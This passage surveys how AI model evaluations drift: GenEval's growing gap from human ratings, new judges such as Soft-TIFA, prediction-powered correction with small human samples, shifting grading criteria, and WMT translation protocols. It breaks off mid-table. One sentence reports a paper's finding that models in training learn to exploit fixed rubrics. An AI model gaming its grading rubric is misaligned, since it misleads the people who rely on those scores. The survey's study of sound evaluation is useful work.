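To validate GenEval, Ghosh and colleagues had five crowd workers describe and rate each of 1,200 images. A third of the images were search results from a web collection, and the rest were generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL. GenEval agreed with a worker's verdict 83% of the time, while two workers agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five workers agreed, GenEval matched them on 91%. IF-XL, the best model tested at the time, passed only 61% of the checks.

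Some weaknesses were already visible. The outline of an object with holes could include the background visible through them, which caused errors in the colour check. The detector also merged overlapping objects of the same type and performed poorly on simple drawings.

### New human ratings in 2025

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the human check with eight models released from 2022 to 2025. Each model produced one image per prompt, and six also produced a second set from prompts that a language model had expanded with more detail, as many current systems do automatically. Three raters judged whether each image matched the original prompt, and the majority decided. The raters answered a separate question about image quality, to make them less likely to reject a correct image for looking bad. The check took 23,226 ratings.

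| Model | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
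| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores for the two oldest models were within about three points of the human scores, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points below the human score. Papers on new image models usually claimed gains of two or three points on GenEval, far less than this error. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Bagel, while people ranked it first.

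The low automatic scores also hid a ceiling effect. People accepted nearly 97% of Gemini's images for rewritten prompts, although its automatic score of 82.1 on the same images suggested plenty of room for improvement. Human raters gave the four best models scores between 94.8 and 96.7 on these prompts, so the test could no longer separate them.

### Why the error grew

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to the changing look of generated images. The detector and CLIP stayed the same, while newer generators produced images less and less like those on which the two had worked well. Some of GenEval's rules also fail on realistic scenes. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the boxes around the two objects overlap heavily, so GenEval would probably reject it.

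But the gap would have grown somewhat even if the judge had remained equally accurate. Suppose it wrongly fails 12% of correct images and wrongly passes 13% of incorrect ones, whichever model made them:

score = 0.88 × share of correct images + 0.13 × share of incorrect images

People accepted 42.5% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images. For that model, the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel out, and the formula gives 44.9, almost exactly GenEval's score. Bagel made few incorrect images that the judge could wrongly pass, so wrong failures outnumber wrong passes. The formula gives 78.8, the same as GenEval's score and nine points below the human score. The error rates were chosen to fit these scores, but with them the formula also comes within a point of Qwen-Image's score.

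Fixed error rates don't explain Gemini's score, for which the formula gives 82.8 instead of 75.4. They also can't put a better model below a worse one, as GenEval did with Gemini and Bagel. The judge therefore seems to make more mistakes on some newer models' images, but more than half of Gemini's 17.7-point gap could have appeared without any such change. A check on weak models mainly tests whether a judge can recognise failures. It is a weaker test of how often the judge will reject good work, which matters most once nearly all the work is good.

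*EPIC* (May 2026), a paper on a method for controlling image generators, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. This suggests that GenEval was wrong about most of the images it failed, though GPT-5.5 may be too lenient and did not re-examine the images that GenEval had passed.

Developers still publish GenEval scores. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a family of image models, includes them for "historical continuity" but warns that they differ substantially from human preference. It lists the open model HiDream-O1-Image at 0.90 out of 1. At that level, a higher score may only mean that a model's images suit the detector better.

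### GenEval 2 and its new judge

Kamath and colleagues made the new test, GenEval 2, harder by combining more requirements in each prompt. They count every object, attribute, number and relation as one "atom", so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The test has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten atoms. The prompts use 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, and include materials, patterns, verbs such as "chasing", and numbers up to seven.

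Raters judged each atom separately. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best result, with 85.3% of atoms correct, but only 35.8% of its images had every atom right. Current models usually draw the right objects but have trouble with counting, positions and verbs, and on the longest prompts they almost never get everything right.

The new judge, Soft-TIFA, puts one question per atom to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. It records the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then combines the n probabilities with a geometric mean:

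score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose an image for the pig prompt shows four pigs instead of three. The judge might give 0.05 for the number of pigs and 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95 for the other atoms. The ordinary average is 0.77, but the geometric mean is 0.52, because one very low score lowers it more.

A person would mark that image wrong, so Soft-TIFA scores are higher than the share of images that people accept. Without rewritten prompts, Gemini scored 44.6 under Soft-TIFA, while raters found 31.0% of its images fully correct. This gap is nearly as large as the one that discredited GenEval, but in the opposite direction. The score is therefore not a percentage of correct images, though the gap matters less if evaluators use the score only to rank models or images.

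Soft-TIFA ranks images well. Given a randomly chosen correct image and a randomly chosen incorrect one, it scores the correct image higher 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, an older method that uses a single question about the whole prompt, does so 92.4% of the time with the same vision-language model.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether Soft-TIFA, the new judge, would keep agreeing with human ratings for longer than VQAScore. They ran both methods with three vision-language models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. VQAScore agreed well with people on image generators older than the vision-language model it used, and progressively less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement declined less, perhaps because a question such as "how many pigs?" is easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of image. The test covered only eight generators and about three years, and the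 researchers accept that Soft-TIFA may also drift from human ratings.

They advise evaluators to use open models as judges, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one. An open judge can still drift, but evaluators can later replace it and rescore stored images with little effort. Some researchers already use two judges. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image models, also reports scores from a second vision-language model. If the two judges begin to disagree about a new generator, evaluators have a good reason to collect human ratings, though both judges can also make the same mistake.

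### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered estimation doesn't require the judge to be right. The judge scores every output, people rate a small random sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

estimate = automatic average over all outputs + average of (human − automatic) over the rated sample

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 translations and the automatic average is 80 out of 100. People rate five of them, a number kept small here for the arithmetic:

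| Translation | Human score | Automatic score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 78 | −8 |
| 2 | 90 | 92 | −2 |
| 3 | 60 | 74 | −14 |
| 4 | 85 | 88 | −3 |
| 5 | 75 | 83 | −8 |
| Average | 76 | 83 | −7 |

The estimate is 80 − 7 = 73. The human ratings alone would give 76, but the judge scored these five translations three points higher than the full set, which suggests that they were better than average. The estimate is also more precise, because the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores vary much less than the human scores, which range from 60 to 90. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, falls from 5.3 points to about 2.1.

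The judge can be far too generous or too strict without biasing the result, because the same tendency appears in both the full average and the sample. The sample must be drawn at random from the outputs under evaluation. An evaluator can't reuse a correction from 2023 for a model released in 2026, so people have to look at current outputs.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose people accept 186 of 200 images and the judge passes 150, with 148 passing both. The human ratings alone have a standard error of 1.8 points. Adding the full correction, with 5,000 other images scored automatically, raises it to about 3. The solution is to multiply all the automatic scores by a weight, λ:

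estimate = λ × automatic average over unrated outputs + average of (human − λ × automatic) over the rated sample

λ sets how much the judge's scores count, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. The best value depends on how closely the automatic scores follow the human ones. Here it is about 0.2, which reduces the standard error to about 1.7. A judge that has drifted this far saves only a little work.

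### How much it saves in translation

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They estimated the difference between two systems' average human scores, and calculated how many fewer ratings an evaluator would need for the same precision. When there are many unrated outputs, the saving is approximately

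share of ratings saved = r²

where r is the correlation between human and automatic score differences for the same sentence. The best metric in each dataset was a neural one:

| Dataset | Best metric | Ratings saved | Saved with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
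| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

An evaluator who needed 1,000 ratings could therefore use roughly 810 to 910. The savings are small even for metrics that rank whole systems well. COMET-22's average scores for the Chinese-to-English systems correlated at 0.94 with the human averages, yet it saved only 9% of the ratings. Averaging over many sentences hides the metric's mistakes on single sentences, but those mistakes limit how many human ratings it can replace.

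Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA alone, a metric based on a language model. The intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

In simulations with only 20 rated outputs, a standard significance test on the corrected estimates found a difference between equal systems up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with many random reversals of the score differences, stayed near 5%. The choice of sentences can also affect precision more than the metric does. For English to German, having people rate different sentences for each system would have more than doubled the variance of the human-only estimate, and offsetting that would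 take far more ratings than MetricX saves.

### When the human ratings are out of date

Prediction-powered estimation estimates the score that people would have given if they had rated everything. If their ratings don't measure what they are meant to measure, the method makes the estimate more precise but doesn't fix that problem. At WMT 2020, crowd workers ranked a human translation from Chinese below every system, while professionals later ranked it above all of them. Applying the method to the crowd's ratings would have produced the same ranking as the crowd's, with smaller margins of error.

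The method can't remove a ceiling effect either. On GenEval with rewritten prompts, it would correct Gemini's 82.1 to about 97, but the other leading models would also end up around 95. Evaluators needed harder prompts and new ratings to separate them. If users now care more about whether an image looks good than whether it contains three dogs, evaluators have to ask people how good the images look instead.

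## How evaluators change their criteria while grading, 2024–2026

Evaluators can change their criteria while grading. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, described this in people who label emails or web pages as training data. Their idea of a category such as spam shifts as they work, so their early and late labels may not match. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found something similar in people grading language model outputs and called it criteria drift. They concluded that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs, which would be a problem for any protocol meant to last.

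### EvalGen and its nine users

EvalGen helps developers write automatic checks for applications built on language models. GPT-4 reads the application's prompt and suggests pass-or-fail criteria, such as a word limit, which the user can edit. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, some as short code and others as prompts for a language model to judge the output. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches those marks.

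Two rates measure the match. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they reject. EvalGen combines them:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Four EvalGen checks had 73% coverage and a 39% false failure rate on 100 product descriptions, for an alignment of 66%. SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone, used nine checks and had only 49% coverage at the same false failure rate. The two tools did equally well on 84 outputs about calls between doctors and patients. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded all the outputs themselves, so these results provide little evidence about users who are less sure what they want.

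Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners, including software engineers and startup executives, use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or things named in each of 100 tweets, with a sentence about each. The prompt told it not to list hashtags. Six participants asked for suggested criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading. Afterwards, the nine rated how well the checks matched their grades, giving an average of 3.8 out of 7. The scores were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria.

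### New criteria and looser ones

Five of the nine evaluators wanted to add criteria when they noticed a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had a criterion that the listed names should be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output with even one exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to accept an output if most of its names were proper nouns.

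Hashtags caused a similar problem. Some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", so one participant wondered whether the name was acceptable without the symbol. A second participant didn't want Nike listed at all if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, while a third wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave the second and third participants the same check, a search for the "#" character, which matched the third's grades but not the second's.

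Adding a criterion can catch a fault that the evaluator had overlooked, whereas loosening one from "all" to "most" lets the model pass with the same fault. The strict rule may have been unreasonable, but in this case the model's usual behaviour helped set the standard for judging it. One participant resisted drift, twice giving a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

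In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They still confused one criterion with another, and they tended to judge credibility by the number of references rather than by whether the references were genuine.

### The argument against fixing criteria in advance

Shankar and colleagues argue that people need criteria to grade outputs, but some of those criteria become clear only through grading, so nobody can write a complete list before grading starts.

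The first premise is too strong as a general claim, though it holds for grading that someone else has to repeat. People can say which answer they prefer without naming a criterion, as Arena's voters do, and two of the nine participants started by marking outputs good or bad. But unwritten criteria are hard to apply consistently, and even harder to pass on to another rater or an automatic judge. Three participants struggled to keep all their criteria in mind.

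The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from people who had never done this task before. They might have foreseen some of the difficulties by reading the prompt more carefully, since a person can ask whether "#Nike" counts as a mention of Nike without seeing 100 outputs. Eight of the nine were also pleasantly surprised by how well the criteria GPT-4 suggested from the prompt alone matched what they wanted. Still, one of the two who graded first found rules that were not in the prompt. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports a milder change, in which experts who reviewed a chatbot's answers and an automatic judge's ratings mainly made their criteria more descriptive. Some criteria seem to emerge only through grading, but how many probably depends on how carefully people think about the task beforehand.

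Even if both premises hold, they only rule out writing a complete list of criteria before grading begins. An evaluator can grade a pilot sample, write the list, and then keep it unchanged for the main evaluation. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare evaluators to courts, which keep meeting cases that the law did not anticipate. But 40-minute sessions can't show whether criteria would settle after an evaluator had graded several hundred outputs from one model. Even if they did, a new model could make new kinds of mistakes, and the evaluator would then need to review the list.

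Grading doesn't reveal every fault. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected 182 conversations between eight people and language models over two weeks, and had the participants reassess answers later. Some participants changed their ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe they had received.

### Are people just reacting to the answers they saw?

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from such professionals. Each participant worked on three requests, such as breakfast advice or a hint for an algebra problem. They wrote criteria from the request alone for about 10 minutes, then read three model answers from August 2024 and spent about 15 minutes refining or adding criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

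The dietitians wrote roughly as many criteria after reading the answers as before, but on different subjects. The table gives the average number of criteria per dietitian for five subjects.

| Subject of the criteria | Before reading answers | After reading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Fitting advice to the person | 2.2 | 1.0 |
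| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 |

After reading an answer that began by telling the user a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added the criterion that an answer should say right away whether a food is an ideal choice. The criterion is sensible, but the dietitian might never have thought of it if all three answers had left the verdict until the end. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this change is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. They compare such a reaction to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

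The study can't separate the two explanations because everyone read the same three answers. Giving each of two groups of experts a different set of answers would help, since criteria that both groups added would be less likely to depend on one unusually good or bad answer.

Some added criteria were clearly useful. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion against both. The same dietitian also had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the addition probably applied an existing principle to new examples. A general rule against unsustainable diets might cover diets that a list of names would leave out.

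The language models were worse at identifying what an answer lacked, and mostly based their criteria on what they had just read. They also sometimes contradicted the experts. For the algebra hint, one model's criteria included a breakdown of the next steps, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so the student could try it. Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any outputs, then having them review outputs for errors and omissions if the budget allows. They did not test whether either set of criteria produces more reliable scores.

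### A criterion added halfway through

Suppose an evaluator grades ten answers from chatbots A and B in mixed order. The first rubric gives up to six points for correctness, completeness and clarity. At answer 6, the evaluator notices an invented source and adds a criterion that deducts three points from any answer with one.

| Answer | Chatbot | First rubric | Invented source | Early answers not regraded | All answers regraded |
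|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | yes | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 5 | no | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | A | 5 | yes | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 5 | no | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | B | 4 | no | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | B | 5 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | A | 5 | no | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | B | 6 | no | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | B | 4 | no | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | A | 4 | no | 4 | 4 |
| Average of A | | 5.0 | | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Average of B | | 4.8 | | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Under the first rubric, A leads by 0.2 points. If the evaluator applies the new criterion only from answer 6 onward, A's lead grows to 0.8, even though A invented more sources than B. If the evaluator also regrades the early answers, B leads by 0.4, and answer 1 drops from joint first to eighth. Adding the criterion without regrading is therefore more misleading than not adding it.

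Shuffling the answers reduces this bias but doesn't remove the error. In a random order, each invented source has a 50% chance of coming too early to lose points. On average, A would then score 4.4 and B 4.5, so most of the difference the evaluator wanted to measure would disappear.

### Ways to revise a rubric openly

Evaluators can avoid most regrading by developing the rubric on one sample and then applying it unchanged to another. The second sample is also a fairer test, because a rubric naturally suits the outputs it was based on. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by the engineer Hamel Husain that draws on courses he taught with Shankar, advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading examples, because reviewers may then overlook problems that aren't on it. It recommends starting with about 100 varied user sessions and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure.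 It also recommends that the reviewer annotate at least the first 30 without suggestions from a model. For an automatic judge, the guide recommends a total of 100 to 200 labelled examples per kind of failure, including any suitable ones from the first review, and holding back 40% to 45% of them for a single final test. The guide bases these numbers on experience rather than an experiment.

Freezing the rubric works for one evaluation, but the next may need new criteria. The evaluator should then number the new version, because a change in scores caused by the rubric can be mistaken for a change in the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) illustrates this with two scoring prompts for the same judge, both using a scale from 0 to 4. Under the second, the judge must reserve 4 for flawless work and choose the lower score when undecided between two. If a company switched from the first prompt to the second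 without recording it, its chatbot would probably appear to get worse.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) guards against such changes by turning an essay rubric into a locked file with a version number and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes with any edit. A version number doesn't show whether a change was justified, so *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation forms for automatic judges, also asks evaluators how they validated new criteria and whether criteria from one setting still apply in another.

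Regrading restores comparability if the evaluator has kept the old outputs. Arena could apply style control to past votes because it had kept them. Often only some of the work needs regrading. In the example above, someone has to check only answers 1 to 5, and only for invented sources. Limiting the check to the new criterion also prevents a grader who has become stricter from changing the other scores. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes a similar shortcut for labelled data, in which software finds the records that a new definition affects and relabels the clear cases, and people decide the ambiguous ones.

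A rubric with a fixed core and an optional part avoids regrading. The evaluator reports the first rubric's scores, 5.0 for A and 4.8 for B, and separately reports invented sources in the answers checked for them. The core scores remain comparable with last year's if the graders' standards haven't changed, and readers can decide how much an invented source matters. But if the best models all reach the top core score, only the optional part will distinguish them.

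Developers who use rubrics to train models have adopted a similar structure. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a permanent set of base criteria and adds others that it finds in the model's current answers. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues argue in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) that models learn to exploit fixed rubrics, which also miss qualities that emerge during training. Their method finds new criteria by comparing the current model's answers with a reference model's, and it improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Training only has to produce a good model at the end, so early and late scores don't need to be comparable, but an evaluation that runs over several years needs scores that can be compared throughout.

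### Attune: criteria from comparisons

Some tools now derive the rubric from the outputs. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, built one called Attune for scoring large sets of texts, such as essays or patient records. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs and gives reasons for each choice. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria, then looks for the scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible:

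minimise the sum of w × v over all comparisons

Here v is 1 if the scores contradict a comparison and 0 if they don't, and w is twice as large for a tie as for a win. If the model prefers essay X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, any set of scores must contradict at least one of those choices. Users can then change the criteria, fix the score of a particular text, or tell Attune in ordinary language what to change.

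Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Most largely agreed with the criteria it found. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. On five-point scales, the experts rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4.0 on average.

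Attune's users kept changing how the criteria affected the scores, even after the list of criteria had stopped growing. One asked Attune to give less weight to the number of examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning. Users rarely returned to the criteria themselves after a first check, which on its own seems to contradict the idea that criteria never settle.

Chopra and colleagues also compared Attune with automatically improved scoring prompts on three datasets that experts had already scored. The table gives the share of texts that received exactly the expert's score, first with a basic task description and then with the dataset's written guidelines.

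| Task | Prompt alone | Attune alone | Prompt with guidelines | Attune with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of injuries, 1 to 4 | 36% | 60% | 78% | 86% |
| Persuasiveness of essays, 1 to 6 | 12% | 18% | 41% | 58% |
| Relevance of products, 0 to 2 | 54% | 56% | 56% | 62% |

Attune improved accuracy in every case, but on injuries and essays, existing written guidelines helped more than the criteria Attune discovered in the texts. This may be partly because the experts who provided the correct scores had followed those guidelines. The researchers also had to match the guidelines to Attune's criteria by hand.

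The reasons behind Attune's criteria are a language model's explanations for its choices, which may not be the actual causes. Chopra and colleagues warn that a neat list of criteria can make scores look more objective than they are. One teacher spent part of the session trying to work out what the model's phrase "Number of Relevant Examples" meant.

### GrowLoop: a rubric from 50 conversations

In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Amap wanted to score how human-like a chatbot's replies are, a quality people often recognise but cannot explain. They started with 50 conversations and four model replies to each. Three experts had scored every reply as fatal (0), poor (1) or good (2), and the team used only conversations where all three agreed on every score.

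Language model agents study the experts' scores, write a rubric, and have an automatic judge apply it. They look for a common cause behind the judge's disagreements with the experts and revise the rubric. To prevent overfitting, the agents set aside the reply that prompted a revision and keep the change only if it fixes other disagreements of the same kind. They must also delete something from the rubric whenever they add to it. On replies without a fatal fault, the judge's agreement with the experts rose from 65.4% to 86.6% over ten rounds, although these were the same replies the agents had used to revise the rubric.

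One of the resulting rules is that a reply's length should depend on what the user asked for rather than on everything relevant to the topic. The agents arrived at it after the experts preferred short replies in some situations without saying why. In a later test with a cook who was short of time, the experts preferred a single sentence. GrowLoop's judge also chose it, while all nine rival methods chose a longer reply.

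The main test used 178 new conversations with 712 replies. The experts agreed unanimously on only 51% of the replies, and the researchers used only those to compare GrowLoop with other methods. On 355 pairs of these replies, GrowLoop's judge matched the experts' verdict (first better, second better or equal) 78% of the time, while the next best methods reached 58%. When the researchers counted only pairs in which the experts preferred one reply, and gave half credit when a method called a tie, GrowLoop scored 87% and its closest rival 85%. Much of its advantage therefore came from recognising equally good replies. GrowLoop had also generated the test conversations itself, using the same rubric, which may have made them easier for its judge.

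GrowLoop is meant to keep changing. It stores each version of the rubric with its test conversations, and people score new examples when a repeated failure fits none of the criteria. Lin and colleagues have tested one full cycle. They leave for future work a fixed set of conversations for comparing versions of the rubric.

### Rubrics that fit current models too closely

Without such a frozen set, GrowLoop's scores can't show progress from one version to the next. The software replaces test conversations until the best of four chosen models averages between 60 and 75 points out of 100. In the published version, the best model scored 69.5. This prevents a ceiling effect, but a better model in the next version will also score between 60 and 75 if the same rule applies. GrowLoop also requires the ranking of the four models to largely match their order on public benchmarks, so the test is unlikely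 to reveal errors in that order.

Attune has a related weakness, because it can only find criteria suggested by the texts it is given. Three of its users added their own criteria, saw that none of the texts met them, and took this as reassurance that Attune's list was complete. A criterion that every text fails can't help rank those texts, but it may reveal a fault they share. If no current chatbot warns users about a dangerous combination of medicines, a rubric built by comparing their answers may omit the warning, and a later chatbot that gives it would then earn no extra points. An expert who wrote criteria before reading any answers might have included it.

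## Machine translation, 2024–2026: harder texts and side-by-side error marking

The organisers of WMT, the yearly machine translation contest, also keep adjusting their test to suit current systems. In 2024 the best English-to-Spanish translations were close to flawless, and human translations reached the top group in only seven of 11 directions. So over the next two contests the organisers chose harder texts, showed raters several translations at once, and left out human translations in many languages. These changes were meant to separate strong systems at an affordable cost, but they also made it harder to compare results from year to year.

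### Error Span Annotation

MQM, in which professionals mark and classify every error, costs too much for a contest with dozens of systems. Since 2024, WMT has mostly used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which drops the error categories. A rater reads the source and one translation, highlights each error and labels it major or minor. A major error significantly changes the meaning or makes the text hard to understand, while a minor one is a weakness in style, grammar or word choice. To mark an omission, the rater highlights a "missing" tag. The rater then scores the translation from 0 to 100 on a slider with labels at 0 (broken), 33 (flawed), 66 (good) and 100 (perfect).

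MQM uses a formula to turn error marks into a score, but in ESA the rater chooses the score. Suppose a translation says that a company "opened" a plant it had closed. MQM always deducts five points for a major error. If two ESA raters both marked the word as a major error, one could still give the sentence 30 and the other 60.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how well human raters agreed under each protocol. The table gives F1 scores for the overlap between the errors two raters marked.

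| What counts as a match | MQM, WMT 2023 | ESA, WMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spans that overlap anywhere | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| The same characters | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Overlapping spans, both major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping spans, both minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The table can't show which protocol is more reliable, because the two columns come from different texts and raters. The MQM data also cover only two translation directions, while the ESA data cover 14, including English to Maasai, where raters hardly agreed on scores at all. Under both protocols, raters agreed least about minor errors. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors increasingly decide the order of the best systems, because those systems make few major ones.

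Raters also disagreed about the ESA scores. For nearly every combination of language and text type, Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues doubt that this minimum is realistic for such a subjective task. Averages over many passages can still rank systems when single scores are noisy.

English to Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with an alpha above 0.90 for every type of text. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic rather than Egyptian Arabic, and the guidelines required a score of zero for the wrong language. Agreement was high because this fault was easy to spot. The language models that Almaghout and colleagues tested as judges received the same instruction but consistently gave these translations high scores.

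### Texts chosen for difficulty

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of 60 systems. Research teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected the rest from language models and online translation services. Professional raters judged 15 of the 30 language pairs, using MQM for two and ESA for the other 13.

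The organisers found harder texts by a method they call difficulty sampling. They scored each paragraph with a program that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, then averaged the scores for each document. They kept the documents that looked most difficult and removed garbled ones by hand. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos per language and took a clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each. They discarded 90% of the clips after scoring them and about two thirds of the remainder after checking them. For English news, they used only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports.

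Difficult texts give systems more chances to make different mistakes, which helps raters tell the systems apart. But a system's lead on such texts may matter less to someone translating a routine email. The program presumably learned what is difficult from the mistakes of earlier systems, so it could overlook texts that only newer systems translate badly.

Even on the harder texts, the best translations often scored near the top of the scale. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the highest-rated translation of each paragraph in seven of the 2025 language pairs. These translations averaged 94.2, with averages by language pair ranging from 83.4 for English to Icelandic to 98.9 for English to Chinese. Taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates quality, but the figures suggest little room for higher scores in some languages and plenty in others.

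Speech was the most difficult type of text, probably because many systems worked from automatic transcripts containing errors. Literature was the easiest, but this is weak evidence that novels are easier to translate than news. The organisers had too little literary material for difficulty sampling, which they applied only to news, speech and social media posts, and their English literary text was two chapters of one amateur story.

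### An automatic favourite and the human translations

In 2025 the preliminary automatic ranking was misleading, as Kocmi and colleagues had warned it might be. It placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters scored that system considerably lower than the top systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best entry in the category that restricts which models teams may use, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The organisers did not publish the preliminary ranking as a final result, so the error did little harm, but without human raters the contest would have named the wrong winner in most language pairs.

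Human translations were in the top group in six of the 15 language pairs, compared with seven of 11 the year before. Systems may have improved relative to translators, but the two years are hard to compare because seven of the 16 directions on the main list were new, the texts were harder, and the human translations came from different people. For Czech speech, the translators had an advantage because they corrected the automatic transcripts against the videos before translating.

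Marking errors may also put good translators at a disadvantage. Raters can mark a clumsy phrase but have no way to mark an elegant one, so a correct but flat translation can end up with no marked errors. They can still reward style in the overall ESA score, but they may not think much about a text's merits just after searching it for faults. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Ferstler and colleagues, which found that AI translations of literary texts were "fine" but that readers still preferred human ones.

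### Several translations on one screen

Contrastive ESA changes both the scale and the display. The rater sees several translations of the same document in columns beside the source, marks errors in each, and scores each passage of each translation. Unlike the old WMT rankings, this gives every translation its own score. The scores move in steps of five points, and each band has a written description:

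| Score | Label | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | Very good | Little or no proofreading |
| 65–80 | Good | Light proofreading |
| 45–60 | Acceptable | Substantial revision |
| 25–40 | Borderline | Major rewrite |
| 0–20 | Not acceptable | Complete retranslation |

These bands are more specific than the labels WMT used until 2007, because they describe how much work an editor would have to do. That could help scores keep their meaning as systems improve, provided editors' standards don't rise too.

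Zouhar and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using professional translators and English-to-Japanese translations from WMT 2025. They first used the new guidelines and scale while still showing one translation at a time, as in ordinary ESA. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. Raters took longer per passage (167 seconds instead of 151) and marked more errors. The ranking of systems was almost exactly as stable with the new guidelines (0.962) as with the old (0.964), although Zouhar and colleagues report that it became more stable.

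A larger experiment with other raters varied the number of translations on the screen. It covered nine systems and a human translation on 97 passages from 38 documents.

| Translations shown | Seconds per passage | Average difference, two raters | Average difference, same rater twice | Errors marked per passage | Stability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
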